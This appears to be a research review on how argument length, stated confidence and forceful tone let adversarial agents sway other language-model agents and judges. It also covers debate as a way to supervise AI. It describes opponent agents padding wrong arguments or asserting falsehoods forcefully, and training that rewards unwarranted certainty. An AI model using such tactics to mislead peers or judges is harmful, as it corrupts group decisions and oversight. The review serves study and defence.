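Accuracy was about 10 points lower with the longest arguments than with the shortest. Five-sentence and one-paragraph arguments had nearly the same number of words and lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, so word count seems to have mattered more than layout. Additional words had less effect as the arguments grew. On the gender questions, accuracy fell by about 6 points per 100 words between one sentence and five, and by less than 4 points per 100 words between one paragraph and three.

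On other questions, length had little effect on the 14B agent. It lost 10 correct answers out of 1,400 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. It lost no more than 2.5 points on questions about using software tools and less than 0.2 points on the ambiguous bias questions. The 7B agent lost 3 to 4 points on both clear and ambiguous bias questions.

Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to wordy misinformation when the facts are clear. Another possible explanation is that the 14B agent already tended to choose "can't be determined". It almost always chose that option when that was the correct answer, yet it missed about 17% of the clear-context gender questions when working alone. The opponent could argue for "can't be determined" on a clear-context question, but had to name a person on an ambiguous one. The long arguments may therefore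 have worked best when they supported an answer the agent already tended to choose. The accuracy figures can't confirm this, because they don't show which wrong option the agent chose.

### One long opponent or two short ones

Ko and colleagues conclude that one wordy argument can be as disruptive as a larger group of opponents. This can be checked against a separate experiment in which they varied the number of opponents and kept every argument to one sentence. Each added opponent replaced a cooperative peer, so a second opponent changed the split from four against one to three against two.

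| Deciding agent and questions | One short opponent | One long opponent | Two short opponents | Three short opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, clear-context gender | 81.35% | 71.90% | 65.13% | 40.23% |
| 14B, clear-context race | 91.42% | 81.22% | 73.37% | 48.43% |
| 14B, MMLU-Pro | 46.71% | 46.00% | 45.21% | 31.29% |
| 7B, clear-context gender | 77.19% | 74.01% | 73.66% | 65.20% |
| 7B, clear-context race | 85.81% | 82.73% | 83.28% | 76.19% |
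| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.79% | 36.86% | 36.43% | 29.93% |

One opponent with a long argument lowered the 7B agent's score about as much as two opponents with short arguments. For the 14B agent, lengthening one opponent's argument lowered the score on clear-context questions a little over half as much as adding a second opponent did, even though the two short arguments together had fewer than half as many words as the long one. Neither agent's results support treating a longer argument as comparable to an extra opponent once opponents form a majority. A third opponent lowered the 14B agent's score by another 25 points on each clear-context set, far more than length did in any test.

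The 14B agent was also unusually easy to sway. It lost 18 to 21 points on the clear-context questions when two of its five peers were opponents, while agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma3 12B and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less than 5. Ko and colleagues didn't test those four models with longer arguments, so the 10-point effect of length comes from the model most easily swayed by a minority. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Reasoning may help against a minority, since two opponents lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, by less than 1 point on either clear-context set. But it lost 28 points on the race questions and 36 on the gender questions against a unanimous group of five.

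### Better arguments and different styles

The opponents' ability mattered too. When the 7B agent faced three opponents running on the 14B model instead of its own, its accuracy fell by a further 11 points on both clear-context sets. The larger model's sentences were 15 to 18 words longer on average, but judging by how much length alone affected the 7B agent, those extra words would account for only about 1 of the 11 points. Most of the difference probably came from the content of the larger model's arguments.

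In a fourth experiment, Ko and colleagues told three opponents to stress their expertise, present a logical case or appeal to emotion, which changed the length of their arguments by only about five words. None of these styles made the opponents more persuasive to the 7B agent. With the 14B agent, claims of expertise and logical presentation lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group, and all three styles lowered it on ambiguous bias questions, by up to 7 points. The styles had no effect on the clear-context questions, where longer arguments had lowered accuracy the most. A general tendency to be swayed by impressive-looking text would not easily explain both patterns, although the two experiments differed in that the style experiment used three opponents and the length experiment only one.

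### More words or more argument

The results on length are weaker evidence of bias than they first appear, because the longer texts contained more than padding. An opponent that has to fill three paragraphs can give more reasons and invent more evidence. An agent that gives more weight to five invented facts than to one has been deceived, but the additional claims may have persuaded it rather than the length of the text.

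Ko and colleagues also lengthened only wrong arguments, so the 14B agent's fall of 9.45 points on the clear-context gender questions is compatible with either a large shift toward the longer side or no shift at all.

The instructions may also have encouraged deference. The agent had to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in most versions, combine everyone's input into one conclusion. An agent told to answer independently and use its peers only as a check might have been harder to mislead.

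### Padding with meaningless text

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, came closer to testing length alone. In their experiments on factual questions, one agent defended a wrong answer to an exam question that a second agent had already answered correctly. The second agent read the first agent's message and answered again with a single letter. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which it switched to the answer in the message, and the retention rate is the share in which it kept its correct answer.

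The researchers first raised the limit on message length. Each step up in length usually increased persuasion and reduced retention, especially on factual questions. Like Ko and colleagues' texts, the longer messages could contain more argument as well as more words.

A stricter test used Tencent's small Hunyuan-7B model as a persuader that reasons before it writes. The researchers kept its final argument the same, changed the reasoning text that went with it, and gave both to Qwen2.5-7B to read.

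| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random word fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank filler raised the persuasion rate by 16 points, compared with 19.5 for the persuader's real reasoning. The rate also rose with the length of the filler, from 47.0% with 20 tokens to 67.8% with 1,000. Because the filler contained no reasons, this is better evidence for an effect of length than Ko and colleagues' experiment.

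However, only 20 tokens of the repeated conclusion raised the persuasion rate to 62.3%, the same as filler about 18 times as long. When the researchers put one copy of the conclusion into a block of filler, the rate reached about 73%, and further copies made almost no difference. Messages with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were less persuasive than messages with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

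It is unclear whether filler makes an argument more convincing or just makes the reader worse at answering. Hundreds of meaningless tokens separate the question from the reader's reply, so the reader may lose track of the question and follow the last clear statement it saw. The right answer was also always option A and the persuader's answer always option D, so a confused reader that tended to guess D would have counted as persuaded. When Zhao and colleagues moved the persuader's answer from D to A, the differences between models persisted but the persuasion rates changed. Adding filler to the right answer too would have helped separate these explanations.

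Readable padding had less consistent effects in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where it made one model easier to persuade and another harder, so a result from one pair of 7B models is a poor guide to how other models will respond. Zhao and colleagues also found that models resisted wrong answers better when they reasoned before replying. Reasoning lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points on average when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

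The researchers compared factual questions with 1,000 debatable claims that an agent could support, oppose or treat neutrally. Models changed their positions more readily on the debatable claims. This may be partly because they had to move only one step on those claims, such as from support to neutrality, while on factual questions they had to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

Arguments on debatable claims also kept more of their persuasive effect when another agent restated them. In one test on factual questions, a message persuaded 54.2% of the time when delivered directly, but only 19.6% of the time after another agent restated it. In a test on debatable claims, the rate was 63.9% directly and 65.5% through an intermediary.

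### Discussions in which agents write freely

Length may have less influence when no agent has been told to mislead the others. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) had agents play experts, such as journalists or economists, and improve a draft until they agreed. Becker then looked at whether more agents agreed immediately after longer messages.

Longer messages drew slightly more agreement when the agents summarized news articles. The rank correlation with agreement was 0.17 for message length and 0.13 for the length of the proposed summary. For most other tasks, including translation, Becker found little or no correlation. Messages in the summarization task averaged only 35 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of writing three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

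Becker concludes that long messages can "monopolize" discussions of summaries, but also gives an explanation other than length bias. A longer summary can include points that different agents want, so it may satisfy more of them. In that case they are agreeing to its content, even though their instructions asked for a single sentence.

Speaking order could also produce the correlation. The most central agent wrote the first draft, which the others often accepted, and it tended to write longer messages. But it also wrote longer messages in the translation task, where length had little or no correlation with agreement, so speaking order is probably not the whole explanation.

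*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) suggests that arguments of any length may have little to do with agreement. A single round of debate removed almost all disagreement among its agents, mostly because they reconsidered their answers or moved toward the answers they saw others give. Reading the full arguments added only a little. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that adding reasoning to peers' answers changed few additional answers overall. Unusually long messages can still have larger effects than these averages show.

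### When talking more or pushing harder backfires

Talking a lot can make others suspicious. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, studied 21 online games of Mafia, in which most players try to identify and vote out a secret minority. Each game had 7 to 12 players, one of them an agent running on the small model Llama 3.1-8B. Players voted out the most talkative among them more often than anyone else.

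This evidence is mainly about people, because human players cast nearly all the votes. It also concerns the number of messages, not their length. Suspicion could be the cause of the extra messages, not the result, since a player under suspicion has more accusations to answer. The agent's messages were more than twice as long as human players' messages, yet it won about as often as they did.

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined assertiveness among models playing Werewolf, a similar game. The study used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from persuasive to compliant. When the game assigned roles at random, the more persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games and the more compliant ones won 54% to 57%. The compliant models were also better at identifying other players' roles.

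Results varied more when the researchers chose the roles. In each of two arrangements where persuasive models played the werewolves, the werewolves won 2 of 20 games (10%). In each of two where compliant models did, they won 9 of 20 (45%). He and colleagues suggest that a less assertive werewolf attracts less attention. These samples are small, however. The models also differed in more than assertiveness, and greater ability might explain some of the compliant models' success.

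Neither game directly tests the effect of verbosity. He et al. capped the length of every response so that it would not affect the results, and they measured success in the game rather than how often one agent changed another's vote. Hidden roles also give players a reason to distrust a persuasive speaker, and that reason is much weaker in an ordinary peer discussion, where every agent wants the right answer.

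### Are longer answers more often right?

An agent that defers to longer answers may be deferring to less accurate ones. Borisov and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of "verbosity compensation", in which models use more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did this about half the time on some tasks. Wordy answers were often less accurate, and they tended to appear when the model was uncertain by other measures.

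Research on models' written reasoning also links length to error. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones on three sets of maths problems. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, found that failed responses were substantially longer than successful ones across its ten best models, and suggests that models write more when they struggle.

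Hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors, so these comparisons don't show that the longer of two answers to the same question is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 words on every easy question and is right 90% of the time, and writes 300 words on every hard question and is right 30% of the time. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its right answers average 150 words and its wrong ones 275. Yet all the answers to any one question are the same length, so length can't help a group choose between them.

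Agents in a discussion are answering the same question, so the useful comparison is between responses to the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response's length with the average length of right answers to its question. Length made little difference when a question was easy or when the model almost always failed. On questions the model could solve some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average right answer or slightly shorter, and it fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer.

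Agents are most likely to disagree on questions they can solve only some of the time. On those questions, unusually long and unusually short chains of reasoning are both reasons for caution, so neither trusting the longest nor trusting the shortest is a good rule. These results apply to the reasoning a model writes while working out an answer. Peers often see only a finished explanation, which may be longer because it gives more reasons or because the model that wrote it was told to persuade.

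### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would pad each side's argument in turn, perhaps with the prompt Jayarao and colleagues used to add redundant sentences. People who don't know which side is right could then check that the longer version adds no reasons and sounds no more certain.

The number of peers on each side would also have to stay fixed, preferably at two against two so that neither side had a majority. The same model should write all the arguments. The speaking order should be random, because when an agent speaks can greatly affect its influence. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last.

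The deciding agent would first answer each question alone. Starting again from that same answer each time, it would then face five conditions:

1. It reconsiders without seeing any peers' answers.
2. It sees the peers' answers without their arguments.
3. It reads short arguments from both sides.
4. It reads the same arguments with the right side's padded.
5. It reads the same arguments with the wrong side's padded.

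The first three conditions provide the baselines, and the last two show how far decisions shift toward the longer side. Varying a word limit that both sides share can't measure this shift, because neither side is then consistently longer.

The padding should come in several lengths, since its effect may not grow steadily with length. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people were better at rejecting a model's wrong answers when the answers were medium length than when they were short or long. A test that compared only short and long answers could have missed this.

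Liu and colleagues already used much of this design with human judges, in debates over detective stories where they gave rhetorical cues to the right and wrong sides in turn. But they planned for only 80 people to judge the wordier debates, which is too few to measure a modest effect reliably. If the right side wins about 70% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift requires roughly 330 independent trials with the right side padded and another 330 with the wrong side padded. Running that many trials costs much less with models than with people, so researchers could repeat the experiment on current models and on questions of varying difficulty.

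## Does confidence change minds, and does it track correctness?

A confident agent can win a discussion by persuading the others or by keeping its answer until they adopt it. Its influence helps the group only if more confident agents are right more often. Experiments on language models rarely test persuasion, persistence and accuracy together. They also define confidence differently. Some use a percentage the model states, some use the probabilities behind its answer, and some vary only the tone.

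### Surer opponents in debates between two models

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) had two reasoning models from 2025 debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question asks whether a student who drank coffee before a test would have scored lower without it. One model, chosen at random, answered first and stated its confidence. The second model either agreed, which ended the debate, or wrote a critique. The first could then change its answer or defend it. If it chose to defend, the second model had the last word.

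Debate raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 78.0% to 87.5%. Both models changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi could not tell whether they were responding to the confidence score itself or to better arguments that came with it.

Each model faced only one opponent, so differences in ability between opponents cannot explain this pattern. Having a sound argument might make an agent both more confident and more persuasive, as defenders of the confidence heuristic would expect. The more confident critiques may also have been about easier questions, on which a mistaken opponent is easier to correct.

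In their first answers, the models were generally about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which weakens the benign explanation. This was partly because the instructions told the first speaker to be confident. Neither model ever reported less than 60% confidence.

Qwen3 was more persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, but its success could come from its longer responses, its higher accuracy or its slightly higher confidence. Its typical debate response was 739 characters long, compared with 249 for DeepSeek-R1. More than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's responses had 100 characters or fewer, and some were just "yes" or "no".

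In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer even though the first speaker was more than 90% sure of it.

### Influence through stubbornness

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied influence in larger groups with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and describes how opinions change in a network of people. Each agent holds a belief, which is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round,

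new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × peers' belief

The terms work as follows:

- γ is stubbornness, the pull of what the agent believed before any discussion. At γ = 1 the agent never moves.
- α divides the remaining weight between the agent's current belief and its peers' beliefs.
- The peers' belief is a weighted average of what the other agents currently believe. An agent can give some peers more weight than others.

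With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, for example, the three weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An agent that starts 80% sure of Canberra, among peers who average 30%, moves to 65% after one round.

If such a discussion goes on long enough, the beliefs normally settle, and the group's final belief is a weighted average of everyone's first beliefs. An agent's influence is its weight in that average, and it depends heavily on stubbornness. Suppose two agents both have an α of zero, but one has a stubbornness of 0.5 and the other 0.1. The average of their settled beliefs is 86% the first agent's starting belief and 14% the second's. The first agent has more influence because it kept bringing its starting belief back into the discussion while the other's faded, not because it made a better case.

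Bause and colleagues had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds and fitted the model to each discussion. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two older Qwen models. Groups usually ended in agreement, with one or a few agents supplying most of the final belief. The most influential agents differed from question to question.

To find out what gave an agent influence, the researchers measured its confidence before the discussion began:

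confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the options. With four options, an agent that gives each 25% has a confidence of 0, one that splits evenly between two has a confidence of 0.5, and one that puts everything on a single option has a confidence of 1. An agent that puts 85% on Canberra and 5% on each of three other cities has a confidence of 0.58. An agent that puts 85% on Sydney instead has the same confidence, because entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct.

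More confident agents had more influence, and their confidence relative to the rest of the group predicted influence better than its absolute level. Relative confidence here is an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent, so an agent at 0.58 stands out among peers at 0.1 but not among peers at 0.6. A statistical model that combined confidence with other features, such as whether the agent agreed with the majority, correctly classified agents as the most influential in their group or not about 90% of the time, though in groups of five, answering "no" for every agent would be right about 80% of the time.

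This measure does not capture assertive tone. An agent can write "I think it's Canberra" with a confidence of 0.9, or "there is no doubt" with a confidence of 0.1. Models' wording is a poor guide to their probabilities, so the result is not evidence that assertive wording makes an agent more influential. The experiment came closest to testing tone when it gave agents roles, such as a doctor, a careless student or a rookie. The roles changed how much influence agents had, and Bause and colleagues suggest that perceived confidence may be part of the reason. But the instructions for the student and the rookie also told the agent to make mistakes.

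It is less clear whether peers could see how sure an agent was. Bause and colleagues write in one place that agents did not explicitly communicate their first beliefs, but in another that the basic instructions had agents exchange a probability for each option. If peers read those probabilities, stated confidence may account for some of the effect.

Confident agents also kept their first answers more often than unsure agents did, whether or not the majority agreed with them, and this stubbornness was closely correlated with influence. Much of their extra influence may therefore come from keeping their answers while less certain agents change theirs. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that less agreeable agents gained influence. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody raised an agent's confidence while keeping its arguments the same.

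Discussion made the groups slightly more accurate on hard exam questions. Across three models and four kinds of prompt, it beat a simple average of the agents' initial beliefs in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On common-sense questions, discussion did better than the average in five comparisons, worse in six and the same in one.

### When following the surest agent pays

Bause and colleagues also worked out when a group does better by following its most confident agent than by averaging everyone's beliefs. In their simplest case, each question has one expert, the other agents know nothing about it, and each agent is the expert equally often. They score the group's final belief by its Brier loss, where lower is better. This loss is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

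In a hypothetical group of five agents choosing among four cities, the expert is 85% sure of Canberra and the other four agents give each city 25%. Averaging their probabilities gives Canberra (85 + 4 × 25) / 5 = 37%.

| Belief the group adopts | Probability of Canberra | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's | 85% | 0.030 |
| The average of all five | 37% | 0.529 |
| An uninformed agent's | 25% | 0.750 |

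A rule that is meant to follow the surest agent may still pick the wrong one, because it can misread who is sure. If it does so a share δ of the time, its average loss is 0.030 × (1 − δ) + 0.750 × δ. This is below 0.529 as long as

δ < (0.529 − 0.030) ÷ (0.750 − 0.030) = 0.693

The rule can pick the wrong agent up to about 69% of the time and still beat averaging, because averaging always dilutes the one informed belief with four uninformed ones.

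The 69% applies to the quality of the probabilities and not to the answer itself, which is one reason not to treat it as a general allowance for error. If the group only has to name a city, averaging is always right in this example, since Canberra gets 37% and the other cities get 21% each. If a rule instead picks an uninformed agent half the time, leaving the group to guess, the group names Canberra in only 62.5% of cases.

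The threshold also assumes that the agents who are wrong are unsure. If an agent that is 85% sure of Sydney replaces one of the uninformed agents, following it gives a loss of 1.63, more than twice the loss from following an uninformed agent, while averaging gives a loss of 0.62. The rule then beats averaging only if it picks the wrong agent less than 37% of the time. It can't do that from confidence alone, because the expert and the mistaken agent both have a confidence of 0.58, and choosing between them at random is wrong half the time. If the mistaken agent is 90% sure, the rule follows it every time. Averaging then also puts Sydney narrowly ahead, but with a probability of 34%, which at least shows anyone who uses the answer that the group is unsure.

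Confidence is most useful when a majority is wrong but not very sure. Suppose the other four agents each put 50% on Sydney, 20% on Canberra and 15% on each of the remaining cities. Averaging gives Sydney 41% and Canberra 33%, so the group picks Sydney even though the surest agent correctly favors Canberra. Bause and colleagues show a real discussion of this kind, in which the most confident agent persuaded a mistaken majority to adopt its answer.

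### Forceful falsehoods against neutral truths

Researchers can change an agent's tone by asking for it. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions about common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One agent explained the right answer in a neutral, factual tone. Another defended a false answer with force and emotion, under instructions to show no doubt. A judge read both in random order, picked the one it thought correct and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Both agents and the judge ran on the same small model, and the researchers repeated the test with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

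The basic measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna's main measure counts confident errors more heavily:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

The judge's confidence is its rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability the model assigned to its verdict. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.736. If a judge gets one question wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and two right with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, the plain override rate is 33% and the weighted rate is 45%.

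Agarwal and Khanna set word limits from 30 to 300 words. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest at around 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, Mistral 7B's rate rose again, Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low, and two others ended higher at 300 words. They suggest that very short answers omit detail a judge needs, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

The experiment can't confirm either suggestion. Both sides always had the same word limit, so neither had an advantage in length, and the dip reflects how well judges did as the whole exchange got longer. Only the false side argued forcefully, so a fall in accuracy could come from its tone, the content of its claims or the extra text the judge had to read. Ko and colleagues' test of appeals to expertise has the same limitation, since only opponents with wrong answers made such appeals.

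A small judge may also choose the false answer because it already favored it, since the questions target misconceptions that models often pick up from their training text. A comparison in which both explanations are neutral would show how many of the overrides depended on forcefulness.

### How judges treat hedged answers

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, varied how confident both answers in a pair sounded. They took 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o add phrases of certainty or doubt to one answer, both or neither. People checked that the phrases fitted naturally. Five model judges, all from 2024 or earlier, saw each pair in both orders and were asked to pick the correct answer.

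Because each kind of wording appears on the right side in some trials and on the wrong side in others, the results give the shift toward it, in percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy, both plain | Plain over emphatic | Plain over hedged | Emphatic over hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 8.4 | 23.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 5.7 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 3.6 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
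| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Every judge favored plain answers over emphatic ones and emphatic answers over hedged ones. For example, "the capital is Sydney" would have done better than "I am certain that the capital is Sydney".

The penalty for emphasis may partly reflect clumsy prose. One of the examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few people would write. The penalty for hedging is larger. It might be sensible in ordinary use, where a model's hedging can indicate something about how certain it is. Here the hedges indicated nothing about certainty, because the researchers added them without regard to which answer was right.

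The shifts were much smaller for the more accurate judges. A judge that can tell which answer is right needs other cues less, as the substitution account of human listeners predicts. But ability did not protect judges in a second test, in which they graded single answers with the reference answer provided. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while for GPT-4 Turbo it rose slightly. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound like a refusal to answer, so judges may have rejected these answers for failing to commit.

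Emphatic or hedged wording hardly affected people doing the same task with the same kind of reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on emphatic ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. Nine people took part, with three marking each version of 100 answers.

Hedging mattered most when correctness did not determine which answer was better. Lee and colleagues compared a stronger GPT model with a weaker one on requests where both answers, only one, or neither might be right. Llama-3-70B chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when the wording was plain, but only 22.8% of the time when those answers contained hedges.

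All of these judges are now old. The trend in the table suggests that current judges would show smaller shifts between a right answer and a wrong one, but GPT-4o's behavior with a reference answer is a reason to test this.

### Confidence rises during discussion, right or wrong

Two opponents' chances of winning a debate must add up to 100%, so we can check their estimates for overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models of the time. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet from 0 to 100 that it would win.

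The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening speech, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3 after the last. The two sides' final estimates added up to about 167% on average, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended with a bet of 75 or more. Both sides usually raised their bets, although their opponent's objections gave them reason to become less sure, or at least one side's confidence should have fallen as the other's rose.

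Different skill levels do not explain the result, because it persisted when models debated copies of themselves:

| Condition | First bet | Last bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, with bets visible to the opponent | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Telling the models their true chance of winning removed the initial overconfidence, but their bets still rose over the debate. Making the bets public changed little. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

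These are bets on winning an argument for an assigned side, and a model could expect to win while doubting that its side is right. Peer discussion tests confidence in the answer more directly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents, usually three, five or seven, on eight sets of tasks, including medical questions, finance and coding. The agents used open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, the agents answered alone, then saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could revise their answers for up to five rounds.

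Average stated confidence rose by 10.49 points, to 89.34, in discussions that ended with the wrong answer, and by 5.54 points, to 93.10, in those that ended with the right one. These figures imply starting levels of roughly 79 and 88, so the gap between wrong and right discussions shrank from about nine points to less than four.

Confidence started lower in wrong discussions, which accounts for much of why it rose more there than in right ones. It closed about half of the distance to 100 in wrong discussions and about 45% in right ones. The more serious problem is that confidence rose substantially in both, so by the end it was a less reliable sign of which groups were right than it had been at the start. A developer who wants to use stated confidence would do better to record it before the agents read one another's answers.

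Agents' confidence also rose after they changed their answers, by 10.56 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 7.42 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Vamosi's two models behaved similarly. When one conceded, its confidence often rose well above its earlier level, and when it defended its answer, criticism did not lower its confidence.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because agreement can be evidence. If three agents each choose correctly between two answers 70% of the time and make their errors independently, an answer they all give has odds of (7/3)³ to 1 of being right, or a probability of about 93%. If they share a misconception and always answer alike, the probability stays at 70%. Reading one another's answers makes agents' errors less independent, so agreement late in a discussion justifies less extra confidence than agreement in the first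 round.

Pitre and colleagues' data fit this. Groups that agreed in the first round, when the agents answered separately, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds. Harder questions take longer to settle, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. Either way, a group that starts out divided and ends up 90% sure is much more confident than the accuracy of such groups justifies.

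### Confidence read from a model's probabilities

An agent's internal confidence might be a better guide than anything it writes about itself. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this on essay marking in *The Confident Liar*. A "Constructor" argued for a range of marks, and an "Auditor" looked for flaws in its reasoning. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. To measure internal confidence, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each word or part of a word it wrote. A GPT-5 mini judge rated the reasoning in each response.

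More confident responses tended to contain better reasoning, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation averaged 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Confidence was a better indicator of severe failures, such as invented evidence. When one response had such a failure and another did not, the one without it was more confident 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each measure. They compared confidence only with another model's assessment of the reasoning, and have no results yet on whether the final marks were correct.

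Through the middle of a response, the Auditor's average probability was about 0.05 lower than the Constructor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more possible things to say at each point, which makes its words harder to predict even when its criticism is sound. A group that compared agents' probabilities and trusted the more probable text would then favor the agent that proposes an answer over the one that checks it.

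Bause and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by using the probabilities of the possible answers rather than of the words. With GPT-5.4 Mini on exam questions, agents that were surer than their peers also tended to put more probability on the right answer. This compares agents within a group on the same question, which is the comparison a group needs when choosing between them. But the result partly reflects how often the model was right. The averaged first beliefs picked the right answer about 80% of the time, and on those questions a surer agent will usually have put more probability on it. On questions that mislead most agents, the same measure would favor the agents surest of the wrong answer, as Koriat found with people.

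### How preference training can reward certainty

Training on raters' preferences gives models a reason to sound surer than they are. The strength of that incentive depends on the reward model, which developers commonly fit to raters' choices so that

log-odds that the rater prefers A = score of A − score of B

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of two GPT models shows how training on such verdicts could discourage hedging. The stronger model was preferred 58.6% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.35. When its answers were hedged, the rate fell to 22.8%, a disadvantage of 1.22. A reward model trained on those verdicts would deduct about 1.57 for the hedges, or four and a half times the original difference between the two models. A chatbot trained with that reward model would gain far more by dropping its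 hedges, even from answers it was unsure of, than by improving its answers by the original difference.

Those verdicts came from a model judge, and developers do use model judges to supply preferences. Human raters may penalize hedging less. Those in Lee and colleagues' study barely penalized it, but they had a reference answer to check against. A rater without one may well take a hedge as a sign of ignorance.

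Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research in which models' calibration got worse after training on human feedback. Like Zhang and colleagues' results, this is consistent with a reward for certainty, but other effects of the training could also explain it. Developers can also directly reward agents for giving calibrated confidence scores, as Zhu and colleagues did.

The incentive to drop hedges should be strongest on questions that raters cannot check, because a rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will reject "the capital is Sydney" even if an agent states it without hedging.

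## Does a chance to reply cancel the advantage?

A long or confident argument may have less effect in a debate, because the opponent can point out its faults before the judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems partly because a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognize it once an opponent points it out. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, an agent trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly.

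### How a reply could work against length and confidence

Under the rules Irving and colleagues had in mind, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. This makes it risky to add weak arguments. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the opponent can expose. A debater who makes three arguments then has a 27% chance of having a flaw exposed, and one who makes eight has a 57% chance. But if the judge counts the arguments left standing, the debater who made eight keeps 7.2 on average and the debater who made three keeps 2.7. Whether a chance to reply cancels the advantage of length therefore depends on how the judge scores the debate. Irving and colleagues expected that some people would find their rule unnatural, and would go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that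 another point was misleading.

They also suggested requiring debaters who combine several pieces of weak evidence to state how confident they are in each one. An opponent could then attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated its strength. For example, an opponent could attack an advocate of Sydney for calling the city's size proof that it is the capital, but not for calling it slight evidence.

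Neither rule deals with pure padding. A sentence that repeats an earlier one makes no new claim, so the opponent has nothing to refute and can only complain about the repetition. A reply may also fail if the judge already believes the false answer, a problem Irving and colleagues listed among their main worries.

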